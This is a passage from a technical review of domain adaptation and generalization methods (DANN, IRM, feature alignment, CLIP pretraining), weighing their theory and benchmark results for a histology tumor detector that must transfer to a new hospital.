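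$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2}\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2$$

For 50% and 10% with perfect matching, Zhao and colleagues' bound is only about 0.07. They say that their bound isn't always the tightest, and the simple counting argument gives a much stronger one in this example.

They also trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digit images with different class frequencies. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations, then declined slowly while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, though wrong-class matching could produce the same curve. Either way, someone who watches only source accuracy would train for too long, and choosing a better stopping point requires target labels.

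A developer who knows the target's class frequencies, for example from the audit sample, can reweight the source examples to match them before aligning features. Black-box shift estimation is less suitable here because it assumes that the images within each class are unchanged, and if that were true, there would be no need to align features.

### How many domains IRM needs

IRM doesn't force the features to match, so the argument about flagged shares doesn't apply to it. Its weakness is the number of training domains. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyze a model of the data in which some features have the same relation to the label everywhere, and $d_e$ others, the *environmental* features, have a relation that varies by domain. When the observed data are a linear function of these features, IRM with $E$ training domains is sure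 to discard the environmental ones only if

$$E>d_e$$

With fewer domains, some solution that uses environmental features satisfies all of IRM's constraints and has a lower training loss than the correct solution. IRM will therefore select it, even with unlimited data from each domain.

For example, suppose that tumor patches at hospital A are on average 1 unit redder and 3 units sharper than healthy ones, while at hospital B they are 3 units redder and 1 unit sharper, with the same variation around these averages. Neither redness nor sharpness alone has a stable relation to tumor, but their sum does, because it is 4 units higher in tumor patches at both hospitals. IRM can therefore use the sum, and the detector will fail wherever tumor patches are paler and blurrier than healthy ones. Each new domain removes one such combination, so adding a third hospital where tumor patches are 2 units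 redder and no sharper would rule out the sum.

Color was the only environmental feature in the digit experiment, so two training domains could be enough. Histology slides vary in many ways, including the color of two stains, thickness, focus, scanner noise and compression. Three hospitals are unlikely to be enough, and nobody knows the right number. The original paper by Arjovsky and colleagues set a stricter condition, under which the number of domains needed can grow with the number of input dimensions, though they hoped that a few would often be enough.

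Rosenfeld and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion for nonlinear data. They construct a predictor that ignores environmental features for inputs close to the training domains and uses them for all other inputs. On the training data, it is almost indistinguishable from the correct predictor, and its IRM penalty is close to zero. In a test domain far enough from the training domains, it behaves like an ordinary model on nearly all inputs, and if the environmental correlations are reversed there, it is almost always wrong. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training will find it. Still, a low penalty is no evidence that the model will work at a hospital very different from those in the training data. Ruling out such predictors requires training domains that roughly cover the conditions of use, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ordinary training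 to do as well as IRM in that case. They extend these results to several later alternatives to IRM, including one that penalizes differences in average loss between domains.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRMv1 can miss the invariance even in very simple problems like those that motivated IRM, and can then generalize worse than ERM. They also find that IRMv1 is extremely sensitive to which examples are in the sample.

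So IRM is a poor substitute for varied data. A developer who can get slides from ten more hospitals should probably do that first, since the slides help with or without the penalty. Another way to make up for missing domains is to use knowledge of which transformations leave the label's cause unchanged. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations* that data from a single domain can suffice if the developer knows enough of these transformations.

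### Which invariance fits which problem

The methods described so far require the features to have different and sometimes contradictory properties. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) shows when each requirement is right. It assumes that some nuisance factor affects the input but not the label, that this factor and the label are correlated because of a hidden common cause, and that only the distribution of this common cause changes between domains.

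One example is a system that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand. Lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops affect the photographs. If staff more often leave the light on for patients with poor eyesight, brightness becomes correlated with disease, and more strongly in some clinics than in others.

Wang and Veitch prove that only three causal structures are compatible with these assumptions:

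| Structure | Example | What should be the same in every domain | Matching method | Is the predictor then robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | Eye disease and retinal photographs | The features within each class | Alignment class by class | Yes, unless class frequencies change a lot |
| The input causes the label, and a hidden factor affects both the label and the nuisance | Review text and whether a reader rated it helpful | The features as a whole | DANN, CORAL, MMD | No guarantee |
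| The input includes both causes and effects of the label | Blood tests and body mass used to predict a disease | The label, given the features | IRM | Yes |

An objective from the wrong row of the table can make the model depend more on the nuisance. The most popular methods align whole feature distributions, which is right only in the second row. Even there, perfect alignment doesn't guarantee good predictions in a new domain.

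Tumor detection belongs mostly in the first row, because the disease changes the tissue and the tissue determines the image. The developer should therefore align tumor patches with tumor patches and healthy patches with healthy ones. This also avoids the 0.4 bound, because it lets the overall feature distributions differ as much as the class frequencies do. Wang and Veitch cite an earlier comparison on such problems, in which aligning within classes consistently did better than aligning whole distributions. Aligning within classes is easy among source hospitals, where every patch has a label. For an unlabeled target hospital, the developer has to use predicted labels, which are least reliable when the shift is large.

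IRM can also work in the first row if the developer reweights each domain to the same class frequencies beforehand. Wang and Veitch say IRM users often do this without reporting it. They place even the colored digits in this row and show that IRM fails on a simplified version of them when the class frequencies differ between domains.

The case for any invariance objective is weaker the more the labels record what annotators saw in the image itself. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that the relation between image and label is usually stable for such labels, so ERM has a good chance of succeeding if the training data cover the conditions of use. They expect invariance to be more useful when the labels come from elsewhere, such as a biopsy result used to label an X-ray.

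Wang and Veitch leave open how often real shifts satisfy their assumptions.

### What a recent variant changes

Newer methods mostly keep these penalties and change how the features are learned. In DANN, the label loss uses only source images, and target images influence the features only through the domain classifier. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give the target images a larger role. Their method, JCAR, has two stages:

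1. Train the backbone on unlabeled images from both domains. A contrastive loss pulls the features of two altered versions of the same image together and pushes those of different images apart, while a domain classifier works against the backbone as in DANN.
2. Freeze the backbone and train a predictor on the labeled source images.

The contrastive loss penalizes mapping all images to one point, and it may help keep different kinds of tissue apart. JCAR did best with networks trained from scratch, where it beat the comparable methods on four of six transfers in one standard benchmark.

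Jiao and colleagues also prove that, with enough unlabeled images, the number of source labels needed depends on the number of features, not on the much larger number of pixels. But their guarantee assumes that the features have the same distribution in both domains and that the label has the same relation to the features. Training aims to make the first assumption true. The second rules out wrong-class matching without showing that training prevents it, and the two together imply equal class frequencies. JCAR therefore has no guarantee in the cases where DANN is known to fail, and a developer would still need target labels to check the second assumption.

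## Judging an invariance objective: its record against ordinary training

Theory shows how an invariance objective can fail, but not how often it fails on real data. Measuring that requires side-by-side comparisons with ordinary training (ERM). For years, published comparisons favored the new methods, but *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a benchmark study, attributes most of the gains reported in that period to inconsistent testing.

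### DomainBed gives ordinary training a fair chance

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz exposed the problem in 2020 with DomainBed, a software testbed for comparing methods under the same conditions. They compared ERM with eight other methods, including DANN, CORAL, MMD and IRM, on seven image collections. Each collection has several domains, for example photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They held out one domain at a time for testing, trained on the others, and tried 20 random choices of settings per method. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

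Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with the best earlier results on four collections, and ERM did better on all of them. On Office-Home, which has everyday objects in four styles, it scored 67.5%, against an earlier best of 65.5%. They suspect the improvement came mainly from a larger backbone, careful tuning and *data augmentation* (training on randomly altered copies of the images). When every method had the same advantages, none beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point.

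The averages also depend on how the developer chooses a method's settings, such as the penalty weight $\alpha$. The table gives average target accuracy over the seven collections for three ways of choosing:

| Method | Best on held-out source images | Best on a source domain left out of training | Best on the target domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
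| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated IRM on colored digits, where color predicts the label better than shape does in the source domains. A developer who goes by source accuracy will therefore pick a model that relies on color. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings this way, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%, averaged over the test domains. When they chose settings by target accuracy, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. So IRM can produce a much better model, but a developer without target labels has no way to recognize it. Choosing settings by accuracy on a held-out source domain didn't solve this, since IRM then scored 36.3% and ERM 34.2%.

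Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings. They don't accept choosing settings by accuracy on the target domain as a fair benchmark, because this uses labels that domain generalization is supposed to do without.

Even with target labels for tuning, IRM's advantage over ERM was confined to the colored digits. On the other six collections, IRM averaged 69.0% and ERM 70.7%. Target labels also helped ERM. On photos from wildlife cameras, choosing its settings by target accuracy raised its score from 47.2% to 52.7%. When settings were chosen on source images, the best other method beat ERM there by 2.1 points. A team that can get a few hundred target labels may well gain more by using them to choose among ordinary models than by adding a penalty.

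*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) examined why the penalties achieved so little. Many methods made features match across the training domains but not in an unseen domain. In other cases, features became more alike across all domains, but those for the unseen domain got worse, which limited accuracy. One would expect both patterns from a penalty that has only a few domains to learn from.

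DomainBed's protocol also has weaknesses. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu (2024) recommends testing on several domains at once and avoiding backbones pretrained on labeled images, since the pretraining data may already cover the supposedly unfamiliar domain.

### Realistic shifts, with unlabeled data

The methods in DomainBed had no data from the target domain. Feature alignment might do better with some, and Sagawa and colleagues provided a lot of it. They added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the WILDS datasets and trained more than 600 models. They tuned every method on labeled examples from a separate validation domain. For the tumor detector, those examples came from the fourth hospital, whose slides are a better guide to a new hospital than the source slides are.

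They compared feature alignment with two other uses of unlabeled data. *Self-training* means training a model on its own predicted labels. In a version called Noisy Student, one model trains on the labeled data and labels the rest, and a second model then trains on both sets, using altered images. SwAV pretrains a model contrastively on the unlabeled images, much like the first stage of JCAR but without a domain classifier, and then fine-tunes it on the labeled source data.

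The scores below are from the target domains, with the standard deviation across training runs in parentheses. The land-use score is accuracy in the region of the world where the model is least accurate, and the animal-species score is macro F1, an average that counts rare species as much as common ones.

| Method | Tumors (Camelyon17) | Land use (FMoW) | Animal species (iWildCam) |
|---|---|---|---|
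| ERM | 82.0 (7.4) | 34.8 (1.5) | 32.2 (1.2) |
| CORAL | 77.9 (6.6) | 34.1 (0.6) | 27.9 (0.4) |
| DANN | 68.4 (9.2) | 34.6 (1.7) | 31.9 (1.4) |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 (1.7) | 37.8 (0.6) | 32.1 (0.7) |
| SwAV | 91.4 (2.0) | 36.3 (1.0) | 29.0 (2.0) |
| ERM with true labels for the added data | not available | 58.7 (1.4) | 44.0 (2.3) |

CORAL and DANN each ran on six of the eight datasets, and both averaged below ERM on all six. Some of the differences are too small to matter, but others are large. When the models predicted a region's wealth from satellite images, the correlation with the true values was 0.49 for ERM, 0.36 for CORAL and 0.33 for DANN. When they predicted the biological activity of molecules, average precision was 28.3 for ERM and 20.4 for DANN.

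ERM's 82.0% on tumors is much better than the roughly 70% from ordinary training in the original benchmark. The difference comes from data augmentation, which included random color changes. Without it, ERM scored 70.8%. DANN scored slightly below 70.8%, even with augmentation and unlabeled patches from the target hospital.

Noisy Student and SwAV, the two methods that succeeded on tumors, don't try to match feature distributions across hospitals. They also made the results less variable, which is itself valuable to someone deploying a single model. Neither was reliably better elsewhere, though. No method beat ERM on animal species, where the unlabeled photos came from cameras other than the target ones, and ERM also had the best average on wealth, wheat heads and molecules.

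Because scores vary between runs, a small trial can easily favor the wrong method. Suppose a team trains one tumor detector with each method, and scores are normally distributed with the averages and spreads in the table. CORAL would beat ERM about one time in three, and DANN would beat it about one time in eight, even though both have lower averages. The team should train each candidate with several seeds, at least for a task as unstable as this one.

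The last row of the table shows how much more accuracy the methods could have gained. With true labels for the added images, ERM's land-use score rose by 24 points, while Noisy Student gained only 3 of those points without labels. Labels for photos from other cameras raised the animal-species score by 12 points, but no method gained anything from the same photos without labels. This is fairly direct evidence for collecting more labeled domains, although few teams could label as many images as these large datasets contain.

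Sagawa and colleagues checked whether they had implemented the methods badly by training on photos and testing on sketches from DomainNet, a standard collection of objects in several styles. All the methods except CORAL beat ERM there. DANN therefore worked on the kind of shift researchers usually test it on, but not on any of the six realistic ones.

### Gains that depend on the backbone and the shift

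In *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) found more evidence of uneven baselines in unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA). They took the published code of several methods, switched off the adaptation losses, and trained on source data alone. The results varied considerably, though they should have been the same. One method's code had a deeper classifier, another averaged predictions over ten crops of each image, and a third used stronger augmentation. Many earlier studies had also tested models on the target images used for adaptation. Kalluri and colleagues put the methods into one framework with separate test images.

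In that framework, adaptation helped much less with a better backbone. With ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, the best adaptation method improved accuracy on the shift from photos to clip art by 20% relative to source-only fine-tuning. With Swin, a newer transformer of about the same size and with the same pretraining images, the gain was 7%. Without adaptation, Swin scored 55.5%, more than the best published adaptation result with ResNet-50 (54.5%). A team that tests an invariance objective on an outdated backbone will probably overestimate its benefit.

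More unlabeled data hardly helped on this shift. With a quarter of the target images, every method tested was within a point of its accuracy with all of them. The bound behind feature alignment suggests that more target data should reduce the error, but the domain classifier used by methods like DANN also stopped improving at about a quarter of the images. Doubling the labeled source data from half to the full set raised target accuracy by up to 10%, while doubling the unlabeled data raised it by less than 1%.

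The type of shift made an even bigger difference. These are target accuracies with the same ResNet-50 backbone:

| Shift | Source-only | ToAlign | MemSAC | MDD | DALN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of objects to clip art | 41.5 | 49.3 | 50.8 | 42.4 | 47.6 |
| Photos of birds to drawings | 50.2 | 62.8 | 62.9 | 59.8 | 61.5 |
| Photos of places, USA to Asia | 34.6 | 30.4 | 33.0 | 30.8 | 26.9 |

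All four adaptation methods helped when the image style changed, by about 10 points or more on the bird images, and all four hurt when the location changed. The harm recurred with two other sets of pretraining images. A likely reason is that a drawing of a bird keeps the features that identify the species, whereas moving to another continent changes both how each kind of place looks and how common it is. Kalluri and colleagues used each method's default settings, so tuning might reduce the harm. But tuning requires target labels, and a team that has them can also test directly whether adaptation hurts.

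A new hospital partly resembles both cases, because a different stain is a change of style and different patients and procedures are more like a change of location.

### The objection that these benchmarks can't reward invariance

The poor record of invariance objectives has another possible explanation, which is that the benchmarks contain little for them to fix. Miller and colleagues, in *Accuracy on the Line*, had found that models with higher source accuracy also have higher target accuracy on many shifts, including the land-use and animal-species datasets above. Write $A_S(f)$ and $A_T(f)$ for the source and target accuracy of a model $f$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ for the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Accuracy is "on the line" if there are a constant $a>0$ and a small $\epsilon$ such that

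$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(A_S(f))-a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_T(f))\right|\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every model } f$$

Baek, Jiang and colleagues say in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that this pattern is useful for choosing between models but doesn't give their actual target accuracy without some target labels.

A harmful shortcut should produce the opposite pattern, because the models that exploit it most do best in the source and worst in the target. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognize a collapsed lung by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Such a model could miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

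But a shortcut lowers accuracy only if it becomes less reliable than the features the model would otherwise use. Suppose the tube agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of source images, while signs in the lung itself agree with it in 75% of images at every hospital. At a new hospital where the tube agrees in 80%, a model that uses only the tube is still more accurate than one that uses only the lung. An invariance objective that removes the tube would lower accuracy on both the source images and the new hospital's, even though the shortcut is unstable. It would raise accuracy only where the tube agrees in fewer than 75% of images.

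Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, turn this into a general criticism. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on shortcuts, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one sufficient condition is that the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses in the target, or becomes weak enough relative to the noise. Most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues audited still show accuracy on the line. They argue that ordinary training wins on these datasets because using every correlation in the source is the right strategy there, so its wins don't show how it would perform in a deployment where a shortcut reverses.

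### What averages can hide

Even a benchmark that is on the line overall may contain cases that aren't. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, look for them as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the source data, and record which target examples each one gets right.
2. Search for a subset of target examples, of a chosen size, on which source and target accuracy have the most negative correlation.
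3. Check the correlation with models that played no part in the search.

For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole target set and −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of the X-rays. For the test hospital in the tumor dataset, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower had about 60,000 patches, or 40% of the total. In PACS, a collection of photos, art, cartoons and sketches, the largest such subset had only 6% of the images. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the method selects for something other than difficulty.

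A team building a safety-relevant system could choose the detector with the best average performance and get one that does worse for a large group of patients. In the X-ray data, the models that were better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. But this subset is hard to describe clinically. One group of pleural findings was present in 68% of it, only slightly more than the 61% in all the target images, so a hospital that wanted to monitor these patients wouldn't know exactly whom to include.

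The finding shows only that higher source accuracy goes with lower accuracy on these images, not that an invariance objective would do better on them. Shortcuts aren't the only possible reason for this pattern. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) trace a breakdown of the line to noisy data combined with nuisance features, which a team might fix more easily by cleaning its labels.

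### Tests in which the shortcut reverses

If the benchmarks are to blame, invariance objectives should do well on tests where a shortcut reverses, and IRM sometimes does. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRM on three text datasets (news articles, book reviews and film descriptions). They created shortcuts in three ways, for example by inserting a word that agreed with the label in 70% of cases in one training domain and 90% in the other. In the test domain it always pointed to a wrong label. IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points of accuracy on data like the training data.

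These conditions suit IRM very well. The researchers froze the pretrained language model and trained only a linear layer on top. The classes were balanced, and there were two domains to expose the one main shortcut. A complete reversal also makes the gains larger than a partial one would. When Grunenwald and colleagues tested more natural shortcuts, such as the link between gender and profession in short biographies, IRM could still reduce the model's reliance on them. But where the shortcut carried some real meaning, they had to set the penalty weight carefully.

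On images, IRM's advantage depends heavily on details of the experiment. Two more studies from 2026 tested it on colored digits. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), its lead over ERM was 3 points with 500 training images and 1 point with 2,000. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), it did worse than ERM. The coloring and the amount of data differ between studies, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful:

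| Study of colored digits | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | 17.1 | 66.9 |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, settings chosen on source images | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, settings chosen on the target | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, 500 images | 69.0 | 72.0 |
| *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, 2,000 images | 90.0 | 91.0 |
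| *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* | 27.2 | below ERM |

In the study with 500 and 2,000 images, the additional data raised ERM's accuracy by 21 points, far more than IRM added at either size. With 2,000 images, ERM came close to the 93.0% scored by a model given only grayscale images, which couldn't use the color shortcut. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* attributes IRM's failure to its assumptions, because the digit determines the color and IRM enforces an invariance that belongs to a different causal structure. A method that infers the structure from the data reached 45.2%. Another method enforced the right invariance with a fixed penalty weight and didn't overcome the color shortcut.

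Feature alignment gets much less support from such tests. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compares adaptation methods on colored digits, faces, and photos of birds in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. Most of the established methods generalized poorly, and some did worse than ERM. The paper's explanation is that DANN and similar methods often align the shortcut, such as the background, instead of the features that matter. The study's own method, which doesn't try to bring the feature distributions together, beat ERM by 38.9 points on birds and 49.5 on faces, so large gains were possible on these benchmarks even though feature alignment didn't achieve them.

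The distribution shifts that Liu and colleagues analyzed in tabular data are also hard to reconcile with the objection. Many of them departed from the usual linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, yet algorithms designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones in the enlarged version of the study.

The objection therefore weakens the case against methods like IRM, which had little chance to succeed in DomainBed except on the colored digits. It weakens the case against feature alignment much less, because feature alignment has done poorly both on realistic benchmarks and on those with strong shortcuts. Its best results are on changes of visual style.

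### When an invariance objective is worth a trial

A developer can estimate whether the trade is a good one. Let $c$ be the accuracy that the objective costs when the shortcut still holds, $g$ the accuracy it gains when the shortcut reverses, and $p$ the share of future cases in which it reverses. The objective raises average accuracy if

$$p>\frac{c}{c+g}$$

That share ranges from about 4%, using the smallest loss and largest gain that Grunenwald and colleagues measured, to 63%, using the largest loss and smallest gain. These are only rough limits because the figures come from different experiments. A smaller share can justify the objective if the errors caused by the shortcut are especially dangerous, as they are for untreated patients with collapsed lungs.

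This calculation requires a specific suspicion about the training data. For the tumor detector, we might suspect that a source hospital scanned most of its tumor slides on one machine and most of its healthy slides on another. IRM can help only if this imbalance is stronger at some source hospitals than at others, because comparing hospitals can't expose an imbalance that is equally strong at all of them. Given the results on WILDS, a general worry that the new hospital will be different isn't a good reason to add a penalty.

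To help decide, the team can test several ordinary models with widely different source accuracies on the audit sample and see whether the models that do better on the source data also do better at the new hospital, both overall and for important groups of patients. If so, ordinary training with a better backbone is the safer choice. Otherwise, the team can train ERM and IRM with several seeds and penalty weights, use half of the sample to choose the settings, and compare the winners on the other half. With 100 patches in each half, this comparison could detect a difference as large as the biggest ones in the text experiments, but not the one-point differences that separated most methods in DomainBed.

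## Choosing a pretrained model: what breadth and scale buy

If ordinary training with a better backbone is the safer choice, the team still has to decide which backbone is better. The usual candidates are models pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images. Some of these models lose much less accuracy under distribution shift than older ones, though only for some shifts. If the improvement comes from the quantity of data, the team should look for the largest pretraining set, but if it comes from web data already containing images like those in the target domain, the match matters more than the size.

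### Effective robustness

Given the trend that Miller and colleagues found between source and target accuracy, a high target score doesn't by itself show that a model is less sensitive to the shift. Researchers therefore measure how far a model lies above that trend. Let $\beta(A_S)$ be the target accuracy that the trend across ordinary models predicts from source accuracy $A_S$. The *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is

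$$\rho(f)=A_T(f)-\beta(A_S(f))$$

Suppose that tumor detectors trained from scratch score 70% at the new hospital when their source accuracy is 90%, and 78% when it is 95%. If we apply $\Phi^{-1}$ to both accuracies and draw a straight line through these two points, the line predicts that a detector with 93% source accuracy will score about 74% at the new hospital. A pretrained detector with the same source accuracy that scores 82% there has an effective robustness of 8 points. Now suppose that training on more source slides raises a from-scratch detector's accuracy from 93% to 95% on source patches and from 74% to 78% at the new hospital. The detector is more accurate at the new hospital, but its effective robustness is still zero because it remains on the line.

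Effective robustness helps show what pretraining does, but it is a poor basis for choosing a model. Mixing random guesses into a model's answers can raise it, because guessing is equally inaccurate on all data. The hospital should choose a model by its accuracy on the target data.

### Five explanations for CLIP

Much of the evidence concerns CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, trained together on 400 million captioned web images. Training makes each image's features more similar to those of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. To classify an image, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose text features are most similar to the image's. This is called *zero-shot* classification because it needs no labeled examples of the task.

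The standard test uses ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labeled photos in 1,000 classes, and later test sets that share its classes. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection process, ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white sketches, ImageNet-R has paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ObjectNet shows objects from odd angles and against random backgrounds. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6.

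CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes separately:

| Possible cause | How they isolated it | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | Earlier experiments with random subsets of the same data | None, though accuracy changes |
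| Captions during training | CLIP and an ordinary classifier trained on the same ImageNet photos | Almost none |
| Text prompts at test time | Over a hundred combinations of prompts and class names | No more than from mixing in random guesses |
| Contrastive loss | Contrastive image models pretrained on ImageNet | Little or none |
| Training distribution | Flickr photos instead of ImageNet photos, with hardly any use of language | Large |

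To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed photos with both captions and reliable labels, so they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photos. CLIP models trained on these photos and their text followed roughly the same trend as classifiers trained on the photos and their labels. Starting from OpenAI's pretrained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

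The training data were 15 million Flickr photos from the YFCC collection. One network was pretrained on the images alone, then fine-tuned on 1.7 million of them, labeled by searching the captions for ImageNet class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the photos and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both were more robust than ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet accuracy.

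This is strong evidence that the images matter more than the captions, but weaker evidence about which property of the images matters. Fang and colleagues credit diversity, but the collections they compared differ in many other ways too. Their models were also far less accurate than the original CLIP, and the one trained on captioned ImageNet photos reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet.

Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) warn in *Caption supervision enables robust learners* that a trend among weak models may not continue among strong ones, which is why low accuracy is a concern. They trained ordinary classifiers and CLIP-style models on the same images, using class names found in the captions as the classifiers' labels. The classifiers were sometimes more robust than the CLIP-style models when trained on LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web images, but always less robust when trained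 on YFCC. The loss function therefore affects robustness, but which loss gives the more robust model depends on the data.

They also found that selecting images helps. A CLIP-style model trained on 2.2 million YFCC photos whose captions named an ImageNet class averaged 10.8% accuracy on the shifted test sets, compared with 5.4% for one trained on a random 2 million. Some of the gain comes from higher accuracy in general, but the gain is large for a change that adds almost no data.

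### Quantity, variety and mixtures

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* that the quantity of pretraining data matters most and its diversity hardly at all, which seems to contradict Fang and colleagues. They pretrained networks on different sets of images, fine-tuned each on 129,809 photos from wildlife cameras, and tested them on photos from other cameras.

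Pretraining on 5,000 images gave about the same robustness as no pretraining. With 25,000 images, the fine-tuned models were clearly more robust, and the full ImageNet collection helped more. Most changes in content made no difference at a fixed number of images:

- Four times as many classes, with a quarter as many images of each, gave the same effective robustness.
- Pretraining only on inanimate objects worked as well as pretraining only on animals, even though the task was to recognize animals.
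- Cutting the number of subclasses within each class to a third had no effect.
- Artificial fractal patterns helped less than photos. Images from the generator Stable Diffusion matched real photos at 150,000 images but fell slightly behind at a million.

Finer pretraining labels helped. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 reduced robustness slightly, and merging them into 17 reduced it more, but pretraining with even five broad classes was much better than no pretraining.

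The two studies used "size" differently. Fang and colleagues varied how much data a model had from one distribution, without separate pretraining. Ramanujan and colleagues changed the pretraining set and then fine-tuned every model on the same large labeled collection, which may have erased many differences between backbones. The benefit of quantity also seems to level off. In preliminary tests, CLIP models pretrained on 400 million images fell on the same trend line as models pretrained on ImageNet. The benefit also depends on the task. Ramanujan and colleagues note that pretraining doesn't produce a separate trend line on the satellite images of the WILDS land-use dataset.

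Combining sources can even reduce effective robustness. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (*Quality Not Quantity*, 2022) trained CLIP models on images from six web sources, with 5 to 15 million images from each. No source was best on every shift. Images from the stock-photo site Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while images from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. A model trained on equal parts of YFCC and LAION had a trend line between those of models trained on each source alone, whether it used 15 million images or all 30 million.

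So adding a second source gave less effective robustness to that shift than training on the better source alone. A larger mixture can still produce the better model overall, because effective robustness excludes any general gain in accuracy from the additional data. Anyone planning to pretrain can also estimate the effect of a mixture without training a model on it. Nguyen and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, gave almost the same trend line as training one model on both.

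Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found a larger role for captions in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, but they studied a different kind of robustness. Web collections have far more images of some classes than of others, and Wen and colleagues measured how strongly a model's accuracy on each class depends on that class's frequency. More descriptive captions, more data, and captions about things outside the tested classes all weakened this dependence and raised accuracy. Part of CLIP's advantage did not come from language. CLIP compares each image only with the captions in its current batch, and an ordinary classifier that compared each image with a random subset of classes became about as robust as a CLIP model trained on simple template captions. Good captions may therefore help with rare tumor types even if they don't help with a new stain.

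| Study | What the researchers varied | Training for the task | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Image source, captions, loss and prompts | None, or labels found in captions | Effective robustness on shifted versions of ImageNet |
| Feuer and colleagues | Loss and labeling rule | None, or labels found in captions | Mainly average accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet |
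| Ramanujan and colleagues | Number and content of pretraining images | Fine-tuning on wildlife photos | Effective robustness at new cameras |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Web sources and their proportions | None | Effective robustness on shifted versions of ImageNet |
| Wen and colleagues | Captions, data size and classes compared at once | None for CLIP; class labels for ordinary classifiers | Dependence on class frequency |

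The study by Ramanujan and colleagues is the closest match for someone who will fine-tune on thousands of labeled slides. Its results suggest worrying less about the exact contents of a large pretraining set. However, they come mostly from one shift, between cameras that all photograph animals outdoors. ImageNet photos are reasonable preparation for that shift, but they look nothing like histology slides.

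### Whether the target is new to the model

ImageNet contains few sketches, so sketches are a new domain for a model trained on ImageNet, but they may not be for one pretrained on web data. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch have near-duplicates in LAION.

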